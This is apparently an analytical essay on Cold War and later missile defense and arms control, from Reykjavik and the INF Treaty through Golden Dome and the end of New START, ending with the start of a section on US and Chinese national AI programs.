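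At Geneva the two leaders endorsed 50 percent cuts in principle but made no progress on SDI. In January 1986 Gorbachev publicly proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons in three stages, starting with half of the strategic arsenals and all intermediate-range missiles in Europe. The plan would also have banned space weapons.

Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, trace this plan to the Soviet General Staff under Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev. They cite Gorbachev's spokesman Andrei Grachev, who said its drafters thought there was almost no chance the Americans would accept it. Gorbachev took the plan more seriously, and since his own generals had written it, he could use it to hold them to deep cuts. Reagan took it seriously too, but most of his officials and allies opposed abolition, and his written reply in February dealt only with intermediate-range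 missiles.

### What each side offered at Reykjavik

Gorbachev opened the Reykjavik meeting on October 11, 1986, with a package of proposals, according to a U.S. State Department memorandum. He offered to halve strategic weapons, including the heavy missiles that most worried the Americans, and no longer counted American weapons based near Soviet territory. He also offered to remove all Soviet intermediate-range missiles from Europe if the United States did the same, without counting British and French weapons.

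In return, Gorbachev wanted both countries to agree not to use their right to leave the ABM Treaty for at least ten years and to confine space weapons testing to laboratories. He also asked for a ban on anti-satellite weapons and talks on ending nuclear tests.

Reagan wanted to replace the ABM Treaty. Under his plan, either country could test defenses beyond the treaty's limits if it invited observers from the other. If a system worked, its owner would have to share it, and both countries would eliminate their ballistic missiles. That afternoon he suggested limits of 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers on each side. He added that such an agreement should not be "held hostage to progress in other areas", in the words of the U.S. State Department record.

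The talks on missiles went quickly after that. Gorbachev handed Reagan a sheet listing both arsenals and proposed halving every category, which would avoid years of argument over separate limits for each. Experts worked through the night on an outline. The next morning the leaders agreed to remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe. Each side would keep 100 warheads on such missiles, the Soviet ones in Asia and the American ones in the United States.

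By lunchtime on the second day, Reagan and Gorbachev had most of an agreement on intermediate-range missiles and the outline of one on strategic weapons. But according to the U.S. State Department, when Gorbachev said his proposals were a package, Reagan replied that there should be no linkage. They were ready to leave without an agreement, and met again that afternoon only after Shultz and his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze, had tried to find wording both sides could accept.

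The table compares the three drafts from that last afternoon. The wording comes from *Telegram From the Department of State* (1986), except for the Soviet position on what would follow the ten years, which Gorbachev added during the meeting.

| Issue | First American draft | Soviet counterproposal | Final American draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping to the ABM Treaty | Five years, then up to five more if missile cuts stay on pace | Ten years | Ten years |
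| Testing defenses | Whatever the treaty permits | No tests of space-based parts in space, only laboratory work | Whatever the treaty permits |
| Cuts by the end of 1991 | Half of strategic weapons | Half of strategic weapons | Half of strategic weapons |
| Cuts by the end of 1996 | All offensive ballistic missiles | All strategic weapons | All offensive ballistic missiles |
| After ten years | Either side may deploy defenses | The two sides negotiate a solution | Either side may deploy defenses, unless both agree otherwise |

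The Americans had accepted the ten-year period that Gorbachev wanted. The drafts still differed on the second round of cuts, because eliminating only ballistic missiles would have left both countries with bombers and cruise missiles. The leaders settled that difference within minutes. Reagan said it would be fine with him to eliminate all nuclear weapons, Gorbachev said they could do that, and Shultz said, "Let's do it." The remaining disagreement was over the testing of missile defenses.

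### The laboratory

The two sides read the phrase "permitted by the ABM Treaty" differently. The treaty banned the development and testing of space-based defenses, but its negotiators in 1972 had left open how to limit defenses based on technologies that didn't exist yet. The Reagan administration argued that it was therefore free to test such technologies in space. Gorbachev wanted the word "laboratory" in the text to rule out such tests, and when he asked whether the Americans had omitted it on purpose, Reagan said yes.

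The Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit* argued that by asking for new language, Gorbachev had implicitly conceded that the existing treaty would not stop SDI. Gorbachev would presumably have answered that he was only writing down what the treaty already meant. But he clearly didn't expect the Americans to follow his interpretation unless they signed it.

Near the end, Gorbachev explained his main concern that if the United States tested in space for ten years while both countries disarmed, it would be ready to deploy a shield just as the Soviet Union gave up its last missiles. He said people would call him a fool if he took such a deal back to Moscow, according to the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), a translation of the Soviet record. This is a commitment problem of the kind Fearon described. The Soviet Union would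 disarm while its rival's future advantage grew, and the laboratory rule was meant to cap that advantage.

Reagan answered that a shield could not threaten anyone once the missiles were gone. He compared it to the gas masks that people kept after governments outlawed poison gas, and said it would protect both countries if a madman built nuclear weapons again. According to the U.S. State Department's record, he also said that he had promised the American people not to give up SDI, and that conservatives were already "kicking his brains out". He asked Gorbachev to drop the word as a personal favor. Gorbachev replied that he could have understood a request to buy more American grain, but not this one. He offered to sign within two minutes if Reagan would ban tests in space, but Reagan refused and they left.

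The two records differ in wording but give the same reason for the meeting's end. Neither contains the line "It's laboratory or goodbye", which Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, attributes to Gorbachev. The records also provide direct evidence for one step of the foreclosure argument, that a leader who has publicly promised to keep a program finds it hard to accept limits on it. It is harder to say how much the promise mattered, because Reagan plainly believed in SDI and might have refused anyway.

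Afterwards, each government described the laboratory rule in a way that suited it. According to the *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*, Gorbachev said publicly that he had not asked Reagan to stop SDI. Reagan wrote in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260* that the focus of the Soviet package was "killing" SDI.

Gorbachev was right that research could have continued, and he had even been willing to allow mockups and prototypes inside laboratories. But SDI's managers were supposed to show by the early 1990s that effective defenses were feasible, and they could hardly have done that for space weapons if they couldn't test them in space until after 1996. Shultz said after the talks that under these restrictions the program could not go forward "at all forcefully". The restrictions were serious but fell well short of a ban on SDI.

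Disagreement over one word ended the meeting, but the larger agreement was fragile and might not have led to nuclear disarmament anyway. The two leaders had moved from halving strategic weapons to abolishing all nuclear weapons in about a day, without settling how to verify it or what other nuclear powers would do. In February 1987, members of a visiting American delegation that included Henry Kissinger told Akhromeyev that Congress would never have ratified such an agreement. Linkage is easier to blame for the loss of the agreement on intermediate-range missiles, since the two governments signed a more ambitious one fourteen months later.

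### How Moscow untied the package

Akhromeyev was still defending the package to the American visitors, who told him that no progress was possible until Moscow separated the issues. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile, gave similar advice at a conference in Moscow.

On February 25 Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, sent him a memorandum making the same case. According to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), Yakovlev argued mainly from American politics and hardly mentioned SDI. The Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, had weakened Reagan, so Moscow had to offer something striking soon if it wanted any treaty before he left office. The Soviet Union was also about to resume nuclear testing, which would look bad in Western Europe, and a new peace initiative would help offset the damage.

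The Politburo discussed the question the next day. Gorbachev complained that Reagan was using the talks to gain time for SDI. When another member, Yegor Ligachev, asked what the country would lose by taking the SS-20s out of the package, Gorbachev answered, "We need SS-20s to delay the deployment of SDI." The remark, which appears in the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987), is unusually clear evidence that he had been holding the missiles back as leverage over the American program. By the end of the session he had decided to untie the package anyway. He suggested announcing the decision in mid-March, but announced it two days later, on February 28.

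Savranskaya and Blanton think that Gorbachev's fear of SDI had faded by then, partly because Soviet scientists doubted that it would work and partly because two summits had built some trust. But his remark about the SS-20s shows that he evidently still wanted to slow SDI down. In the published notes of the meeting, the speakers worry about public opinion, nuclear tests and stalled talks, and nobody argues that SDI had become harmless. It seems most likely that Gorbachev feared the program less than before and had also concluded that withholding missile cuts wasn't stopping it.

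Gorbachev then made several concessions to finish the treaty. When Shultz visited Moscow in April, Gorbachev agreed to scrap the Oka, a new short-range missile that NATO called the SS-23. Soviet engineers had tested it only to 400 kilometers, below the treaty's lower limit of 500. Akhromeyev opposed the concession, but Gorbachev's staff brought him into the room only after the discussion had moved on. Soviet negotiators also offered more intrusive inspections than the Americans were prepared to accept. In July Gorbachev gave up the 100 warheads that the Soviet Union would have kept in Asia.

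Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on December 8, 1987. (Podvig dates the Washington summit to September, the month Shevardnadze visited Washington and reached an agreement in principle.) The treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. *Milestones*, a State Department history, notes that it was the first arms control treaty to require destroying existing weapons. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

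### The chip that did work

Soviet leaders used this treaty to get rid of the Pershing II, one of the American missiles whose arrival had caused the walkout in 1983. Gorbachev told The Moscow Times (2012) that deploying Soviet medium-range missiles in Europe had been a mistake, because it allowed the United States to put Pershing IIs within five minutes of Moscow. He compared this to "holding a gun to our head". He had used almost the same image while preparing for a summit with Reagan, which makes it less likely that he was revising his motives twenty-five years later. American specialists doubted that the missile could reach Moscow, but Soviet leaders never believed them.

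The Pershing II met the conditions for a bargaining chip much better than SDI did. Reagan had stated his terms in 1981, before the missile was in Europe, and he gave the missile up when Soviet leaders finally accepted them. They had no easy way to counter a weapon that might arrive in minutes, though according to Podvig they went to great lengths to make Moscow's missile defenses able to intercept it. Inspectors could watch crews destroy the missiles, and the United States could remove them without disrupting the rest of its nuclear forces.

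The missile didn't produce a treaty by itself. Soviet leaders responded to its arrival by walking out of the talks, and they accepted the zero option only after Gorbachev took over. Some of his reasons for wanting fewer nuclear weapons predated both American programs. Savranskaya and Blanton describe studies from 1968 and 1972 in which Soviet military planners tested the assumption that their armies could advance 150 kilometers a day in a European war. The planners found that troops on a nuclear battlefield could not advance even 50 kilometers a day, and that most would die of radiation.

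### The longer wait for START

Podvig's statement that the Soviet Union "effectively dropped the issue" of missile defense at the Washington summit is true of the INF Treaty but not of START, the treaty on long-range weapons. According to the National Security Archive, Akhromeyev told American negotiators in Washington that strategic cuts still depended on compliance with the ABM Treaty.

The American position had hardened too. At Reykjavik Reagan had offered to commit to the ABM Treaty for ten years, but in May 1987 he told his negotiators to offer only seven. Before the December summit he ordered that the meeting must not complicate SDI, and sought explicit Soviet consent to tests in space and to later deployment. Weinberger's successor, Frank Carlucci, told Akhromeyev that Congress would not ratify any treaty, however good, that seemed to undermine SDI. Akhromeyev questioned whether SDI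 would work and said the Soviet Union could counter it by other means.

Gorbachev had hoped to sign START in 1988. Besides their dispute over SDI, the two sides still disagreed about how to count bombers and what to do about sea-launched cruise missiles. Akhromeyev offered inspections to count the bombs on each bomber, but the American negotiator Paul Nitze refused. Nobody can say how long these two problems alone would have delayed the treaty.

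In 1989 the Soviet government stopped making START conditional on an agreement on missile defense. Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed the treaty in Moscow on July 31, 1991. It limited each country to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, though its rules undercounted the warheads on bombers. Reagan had proposed the same two limits at Reykjavik almost five years earlier. The Soviet government kept part of the link by declaring that it might leave START if the United States left the ABM Treaty.

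### Did SDI give the United States leverage?

The Soviet offer at Reykjavik is the best evidence that the Soviet Union was willing to trade deep missile cuts for limits on SDI. Gorbachev offered to give up all of his country's strategic weapons if the United States did the same and kept SDI in the laboratory for ten years.

Podvig disagrees. He found no sign that Soviet leaders ever considered trading their strategic forces for limits on SDI, and argues that they were ready to postpone cuts until Washington changed its mind. On this reading, Gorbachev wanted the cuts for their own sake and needed the limits to make them safe. The Soviet offer to make cuts if SDI was limited can therefore be read either as a concession meant to stop SDI or as a condition for cuts Gorbachev already wanted.

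Gorbachev's actions after Reagan refused help to distinguish these explanations. For intermediate-range missiles, he dropped the condition and made further concessions, so he evidently wanted that treaty even without limits on SDI. His remark about the SS-20s shows that he had also tried to use those missiles as leverage against SDI, but this doesn't contradict Podvig, because they were not strategic weapons. For strategic weapons, he kept the condition for two more years, which fits Podvig's account of a government willing to wait. It would also fit a government that feared SDI and hoped for better terms from the next president.

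Some of the larger claims depend on what would have happened without SDI, and no archive can settle that. Gorbachev might have offered less if he had faced only the Pershing II and a weak economy. He might also have signed START in 1988. Soviet positions changed greatly between 1984 and 1987, but Gorbachev also came to power in those years, so historians cannot separate his effect from that of SDI. The closed archives of the Soviet General Staff might at least show what its officers advised him to offer.

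Reagan never accepted a new limit on SDI, so the United States did not get the concessions that Gorbachev offered only in exchange for one. The Soviet concessions that ended up in treaties were those that Moscow was willing to make without the limits it wanted on missile defense. SDI's supporters can still argue that it pushed Soviet leaders toward arms control in general, but that would be pressure rather than a trade, and it would not explain why the treaties came after Moscow had stopped insisting on limits.

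Shultz had wanted a trade. Yonas recounts in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* that before Reykjavik, Shultz advised Reagan to "give them the sleeves from our vest on SDI" and let them think they had the overcoat. Yonas thought the program had few if any technical accomplishments in 1986, so there was a case for trading away its prospects while people still feared them. When Yonas asked in 2014 why the United States hadn't made the trade, Shultz said Gorbachev had been convinced that the Americans already had a successful technology. Shultz's answer explains why Gorbachev was so eager for a deal, but it doesn't explain why Reagan turned one down.

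American plans for space may be part of the reason, since SDI shared much of its technology with anti-satellite weapons. Savranskaya's review of Bateman's *Weapons in Space* concludes that Gorbachev was right about the program's offensive potential, though Bateman also thinks Reagan was sincere in pledging not to use it that way. Besides restricting missile defense, the laboratory rule in Gorbachev's package would have slowed work on devices that could attack satellites, and he had also asked for a separate ban on those weapons. Officials who cared little for Reagan's vision of a world without nuclear missiles could still have had good reasons to protect SDI.

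But the transcripts from Reykjavik suggest that Reagan himself was the main obstacle to trading away missile defense. Nixon became willing to trade Safeguard as Congress lost interest in it and his own hopes for it shrank. Reagan, by contrast, had promised a shield on national television before there was a program to trade. By the time Gorbachev made his best offer, Reagan had spent three years telling voters that he would never give the shield up.

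## Entrenchment: missile defense after the ABM Treaty

Reagan's belief in SDI stood in the way of a trade, but later presidents did not have to share it. Entrenchment is the process by which a program gains backers and commitments that make it hard to trade away, even after the leader who championed it leaves office. Contractors come to depend on the program for income and agencies for their budgets, voters come to expect its protection, and officers write it into doctrine, the principles they plan by. An initial refusal to trade may reflect only what one leader wants. Whether the program is entrenched becomes clear when a less enthusiastic leader takes over and either drops it or finds it too difficult to drop.

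By this test SDI's orbital weapons were not entrenched in 1993, since Clinton was able to cut their funding. The Soviet IS-MU, a ground-launched anti-satellite weapon, came closer to being entrenched. Podvig describes several attempts by the Soviet Foreign Ministry in 1989 and 1990 to cancel it in order to strengthen the Soviet position in arms talks. The defense industry defeated them all, arguing that the country would need IS-MU to destroy American missile defense satellites or to use as leverage in negotiations. IS-MU entered service in April 1991, but Russia retired it in August 1993, after the Soviet state had collapsed.

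### A closing window

The leverage argument assumes that the owner can still give the program up. In the inequality from the Safeguard case, $V$, the program's worth to its owner, has to stay below the value of what the rival would concede in exchange. The rival will concede less when $r$, its confidence that the deal will hold, is low.

Entrenchment raises $V$ every year. Suppose $V$ starts at 20 and grows by 6 a year as factories open and legislators promise jobs. If the rival would offer concessions worth 60 for a deal it fully trusted, and $r$ is 0.9, it will offer up to 54. $V$ passes 54 after about five years and eight months. If the rival needs three years to take the program seriously, the two sides have less than three years left to make a deal.

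If the owner has withdrawn from an earlier treaty and the rival's confidence is only 0.6, the rival would offer at most 36. $V$ exceeds that after two years and eight months, before the rival has made an offer.

The rival's countermeasures can become entrenched too. Once the rival has paid for a weapon that can get past the missile defense, it has less reason to make concessions in return for limits on that defense, and the weapon's builders will want to keep it.

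### New reasons for missile defense

As the Soviet threat faded, SDI's advocates needed another reason to spend billions of dollars. According to Bateman, they pointed to the spread of missiles to "rogue states", the American term for hostile governments such as North Korea's and Iran's. They proposed a smaller system, Global Protection Against Limited Strikes, with fewer interceptors in orbit. Clinton continued work only on land-based interceptors, which had support in both parties.

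In 1998 North Korea fired a rocket over Japan. The next year Congress made it national policy to deploy a defense against limited missile attacks as soon as the technology allowed. The Senate passed its version of the bill by 97 votes to 3.

We would expect backers of an entrenched program to find new reasons for it, but they would also have new reasons if the threat had really changed. Presidents' decisions about the program are better evidence of whether it was entrenched.

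| President | Cut or delayed | Kept or added |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | Interceptors in orbit (1993); the decision to deploy on land (2000) | Signed the 1999 law |
| George W. Bush | No major part | Left the ABM Treaty (2002); placed the first interceptors in Alaska (2004); planned ten more for Poland |
| Barack Obama | The Polish plan (2009); a faster interceptor for Europe (2013) | Other defenses in Europe; 14 more interceptors for Alaska (ordered in 2013) |

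Clinton and Obama cut or delayed only missile defenses that had not yet been built. Deployment alone doesn't explain this, because Congress had closed the working Safeguard site in the 1970s. By Obama's time, missile defense also had a law supporting it, an enemy that was testing nuclear weapons, and a permanent organization. Bateman describes the Missile Defense Agency, which Bush established, as the modern form of the office that ran SDI.

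### Leaving the ABM Treaty

Bush called for moving beyond the ABM Treaty in May 2001, four months before the September 11 attacks. On December 13 he gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. He said the treaty kept the government from protecting Americans against missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states, and that Russia was no longer the enemy the treaty had been written for. The treaty was a real obstacle to a nationwide defense and to the tests of ship-based and mobile components that the Pentagon wanted.

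Entrenchment explains only part of this decision. In September 2000 Clinton had left his successor to decide whether to deploy, citing doubts about the technology and the objections of other countries. A president could therefore still hold the program back, and Bush chose not to. The program's supporters made his choice easier but did not force it.

Russian President Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it didn't threaten Russia's security. On June 14, 2002, the day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty the two countries had signed in 1993 that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. The loss of START II is the best-documented harm from the withdrawal, because Russia's parliament had approved the treaty in 2000 on the condition that the United States stay in the ABM Treaty. But START II had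 never come into force, and its prospects were already poor.

Other arms control survived the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Russia didn't use the right to leave START that the Soviet government had claimed in 1991, and START ran until December 2009. In May 2002, three weeks before the withdrawal took effect, Bush and Putin signed the Moscow Treaty, which limited each country to 1,700 to 2,200 deployed long-range warheads by the end of 2012.

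Defenders of the withdrawal can fairly cite the Moscow Treaty as evidence that American missile defense did not make agreement impossible, but the treaty was a weak restraint. Bush had already announced that the United States would cut its warheads to the same range unilaterally, the treaty added no inspections of its own, and its limit applied only on the day the treaty was due to expire.

The North Korean threat has also turned out to be more than an excuse. Podvig (2013) described what was left of SDI as "a few dozen interceptors with a spotty test record", aimed at North Korean and Iranian missiles that didn't exist. In 2017, North Korea tested missiles with enough range to reach the United States.

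The system could do very little against Russia. By the end of 2017 it had 44 interceptors. If operators fired four at each incoming warhead, a common assumption, they could engage 11 warheads, or less than 1 percent of the about 1,550 that Russia had deployed. Even if an American first strike had destroyed 90 percent of those, the interceptors could engage only 7 percent of the rest. Russian planners who took the system seriously must have been thinking mostly about what it could become.

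### Albatros and Avangard

The long history of one Russian weapon lets us check how much of Russia's modernization was a response to American missile defense. In 1987 Albatros was a proposed solid-fuel missile that would launch from silos or trucks and carry a gliding warhead. An ordinary warhead follows a high, predictable arc through space, where radars can see it from far away. A boost-glide vehicle separates from its rocket and flies most of the way inside the upper atmosphere, where it can turn. Ground radars detect it later because it flies lower, and interceptors that work only in space can't reach it.

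Podvig recounts that the project then split. The Soviet government cancelled the missile in September 1989, and designers began work on a simpler, single-warhead missile. That missile became the Topol-M, which Russia first deployed in 1997. Engineers kept developing the glide vehicle and flew it twice in 1990, before the breakup of the Soviet Union interrupted the tests. They flew it again in February 2004, and this time Russian officials presented it as part of their answer to American missile defense plans.

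In March 2018 Putin unveiled the Avangard glide vehicle and several other new weapons, and said Russia had built them because the United States had left the ABM Treaty and ignored Russian objections. Russia showed Avangard to American arms inspectors in November 2019 and put the first missiles carrying it into service that December. In September 2020, while honoring Gerbert Yefremov, who had led the bureau that designed Avangard, Putin said the American withdrawal had forced Russia to start developing hypersonic weapons.

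The withdrawal may have revived the project but cannot have started it, because the project had flown twelve years earlier. The 2004 test came about twenty months after the withdrawal took effect, which fits Putin's account, although engineers may have begun preparing for it before then. No published Russian budget or government decision shows whether the withdrawal revived the project. The link between the 2004 vehicle and Avangard is also partly inferred, but the inference is fairly safe because both came from the same bureau and flew on the same old type of missile.

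SDI is more likely than the withdrawal to have influenced the glide vehicle's origin, though the bureau that promoted Albatros as a way around SDI also badly needed the work. The glide vehicle outlasted both SDI and the Soviet Union, and its backers could later cite a new American program. Programs seem to have become entrenched in much the same way in both countries.

Russia would certainly have modernized its missiles even if Bush had stayed in the ABM Treaty. Its Soviet-era missiles were aging, and the Topol-M was in service five years before the United States withdrew. Avangard is harder to explain as routine replacement, because it is an expensive way to deliver one warhead. But Russia planned to deploy only about a dozen, and its leaders would probably have wanted more if they had urgently feared an American shield. Avangard therefore looks more like insurance against a future American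 missile defense system, with prestige as a secondary motive.

### New START and its Senate price

Obama and President Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, and provided for inspections. In the preamble, the two governments acknowledged that offensive and defensive weapons are linked and that the link would matter more as arsenals shrank. The treaty's only binding rule on missile defense banned converting long-range missile launchers to hold interceptors, or the reverse. Russia declared separately that it might withdraw if American defenses grew enough to threaten its forces. The United States replied that it would keep improving its defenses.

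New START was a major, verified treaty, and Russia accepted it while American interceptors were deployed in Alaska and California. It is the best counterexample to the claim that missile defense rules out agreement.

The ratification debate also shows how entrenched missile defense had become in American politics. In 1972 the Senate approved strict limits on missile defenses by 88 votes to 2. In 2010 even nonbinding words in New START's preamble drew objections. Four days before the vote, Obama wrote to Senate leaders promising to continue developing and deploying missile defenses, including every stage of his plan for Europe. The Senate approved the treaty 71 to 26 and declared that it put no limits on missile defense beyond the rule on launchers. By then a president probably could not have traded missile defenses away in any treaty that needed a two-thirds vote.

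Obama's two cuts are a rough test of whether giving up part of a program makes agreement easier. He cancelled Bush's plan for Poland in September 2009, and New START followed within seven months. But he was also trying to improve relations with Russia generally, and START was about to expire. In March 2013 he cancelled the faster interceptor for Europe, the part of his plan that Russian officials had objected to most. They denied that this was a concession, and no new treaty followed. Relations were getting worse by then, so the two cases fit Gray's view that politics comes first better than they fit the foreclosure argument.

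### Golden Dome

The 1999 law referred to "limited" attacks. Congress removed that word in 2016, and in January 2025 Trump ordered plans for a defense against missiles from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", a group that includes Russia and China. He announced the program, now called Golden Dome, that May. Russian officials had long suspected that the small system was the beginning of a larger one, and these changes support their suspicion.

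The cost depends on what the government builds. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system meeting all of Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, puts his version at $185 billion over 10 years. The annual averages are $60 billion and $18.5 billion, so the different time spans explain only part of the gap. In September 2026 Guetlein described narrower priorities than those in the order. The first stage would use existing systems against attacks by rogue states and surprise attacks meant to kill the country's leaders.

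The Pentagon wants Golden Dome to have a first capability by the summer of 2028 and to be complete by 2035, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). The command system has passed several tests, though officials have released few details. The interceptors in orbit, the most contentious part, are at an earlier stage. Twelve companies have passed ground tests in a competition with about $3.2 billion in prizes, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. The companies don't yet have contracts to produce a full constellation.

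Golden Dome is only partly entrenched. Congress gave it nearly $25 billion in 2025 through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by simple majority, and officials have already committed all of that money. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested $17.1 billion through reconciliation and only $398 million in the regular budget. The Senate majority leader indicated in September that the $17.1 billion was unlikely to come. A month earlier, Guetlein had warned that Golden Dome could not exist unless Congress made it a priority (Novelly, 2026, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*).

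In November Senate appropriators criticized the Pentagon's method of funding Golden Dome and demanded an independent cost estimate. But they endorsed the program and proposed moving $9.4 billion of the request into the regular budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *DEFENSE, 2027*, a summary of the bill, presents such transfers as a way to make funding "stable, sustainable, and predictable". If Congress agrees, Golden Dome would get a little over half of what the Pentagon requested, but its supporters would no longer need a special bill every year. That could entrench the program more than a larger one-time payment would.

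In a joint statement in May 2025, Russia and China called the plan deeply destabilizing and accused Washington of denying the link between offensive and defensive weapons. China's foreign ministry urged the United States to abandon it. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, was milder, calling the program a sovereign matter for the United States and suggesting that it would make talks on strategic stability necessary.

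Chinese leaders have more reason to worry, because a fixed number of interceptors could stop a larger share of a smaller arsenal. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for Russia and the United States. Bateman cites a study that found Chinese military writers mention SDI more than almost any other American military space program. This evidence doesn't show what Chinese leaders say about Golden Dome in private.

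### The end of New START

New START expired on February 5, 2026, but it had been in trouble since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The United States broke off strategic stability talks after the invasion. In February 2023, Putin suspended Russian participation in the treaty, mainly citing American support for Ukraine, but said Russia would still observe the numerical limits.

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. He also warned that putting American interceptors in space could undo the arrangement. Russia was still willing to cap warheads eight months after Trump ordered a nationwide shield, which suggests that the order alone did not close off agreement. But Russia gave up little by offering this, since it required no new cuts.

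Trump turned it down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). He has said he wants a better treaty that includes China. Nothing published shows that he refused in order to protect Golden Dome. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. By late July, Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, was complaining that Washington had kept itself free to put more warheads on its existing missiles, according to *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026), a report for Russian state television.

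Russia continued to ask for talks. Peskov said in September that negotiations would be long and should already have begun (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On November 19, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no negotiations on limits (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

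Trump said that morning that Chinese officials had offered to stop their nuclear buildup if he cut 2,000 American weapons (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). If his account is accurate, they asked for cuts in American warheads, not limits on Golden Dome. That would fit China's usual demand that the larger powers cut first, but Trump is the only source for the offer.

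The planned space-based interceptors are still the easiest part of Golden Dome to trade, because nobody has started producing them. Trump has not publicly offered to limit them. If he or a later president did, Russian and Chinese negotiators would want to know what could stop the next administration from withdrawing on six months' notice, as Bush did from the ABM Treaty.

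## National AI programs and how rivals read them

A foreign analyst studying Golden Dome can look at budgets, contracts and flight tests. Analysts have less evidence about AI programs. The American and Chinese governments have announced several since the start of 2025, but private companies own much of the hardware, and some of the most prominent announcements included no funding.

| Program | Announcement | Resources | Results so far |
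|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate (US, January 2025) | $500 billion of AI data centers in four years | Almost entirely private | Data centers, the first in Abilene, Texas |
| AI Action Plan (US, July 2025) | Win the AI race through deregulation, construction and exports | About 90 policy actions, no budget of its own | New orders and rules |
| Genesis Mission (US, November 2025) | An AI platform to speed up science | National laboratories and their supercomputers | First demonstration due in August 2026 |
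| Renaming order (US, September 2026) | AI becomes "super intelligence" | None | Uneven changes in wording |
| Super Intelligence Force (US, October 2026) | Coordinate agencies to keep the American lead | A few senior officials | Too early to judge |
| AI Plus (China, August 2025) | AI in wide use across the economy by 2027 | Ministries, local governments and state funds | First targets due in 2027 |
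| 15th Five-Year Plan (China, 2026 to 2030) | Self-reliance in chips and software, AI throughout industry | State research money, funds and banks | In its first year |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan (China, July 2025) | International cooperation, mainly through the UN | Diplomacy | No binding limits |

### What Washington announced

Trump announced Stargate with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle on January 21, 2025, his first full day back in office. The companies said they would put $500 billion into data centers over four years. The federal government contributed no money, and construction at Abilene had begun in 2024, under President Joe Biden, so Trump was endorsing a private project already under way. Reagan, by contrast, announced the goal of SDI before he had a program. By September 2025, OpenAI was running computers at Abilene and had plans with its partners for more than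 $400 billion of construction. Chinese analysts could use satellite images to check that the project was real.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*. It calls for faster permits for data centers, fewer regulations, exports of American AI to allies and stricter enforcement of export controls. It also calls for federal agencies to test the most capable models for national security risks, so speed is not its only aim. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a June order describes the plan more narrowly, as a call to remove "onerous regulations" that hold back American leadership.

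Similar wording appears in successive presidential orders. In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump wrote that leadership in AI would promote American "dominance across many domains". The June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), attributes the American lead partly to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation. Yet some of what the order requires is ordinary self-protection. Shortly after promising "global AI dominance", the Federal Register version (2026) gives an instruction to strengthen the cyber defense of national security computer systems.

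The Genesis Mission shows the same mismatch between wording and contents. The order that created it, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Trump, 2025), declared that America was "in a race for global technology dominance", but it set up a research platform. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the Energy Department is to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in a "closed-loop" system, in which AI helps to plan experiments and learns from the results. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research* reported that the department's early tasks were to find federal computers that could support the work and to catalog suitable data within 120 days. The government already had most of these resources. But the department also runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, and the administration said the mission would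 strengthen national security, so a cautious Chinese planner would not see it as purely civilian.

The renaming order of September 29, 2026 changed less than any of these. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that it applies to letters, websites, reports and other documents without the force of law, and that nobody has to rewrite existing regulations or contracts. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence", a deadline that passed in late November. In December, Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI". Trump had just told reporters that the technology "might be too super" at times and called for a little care.

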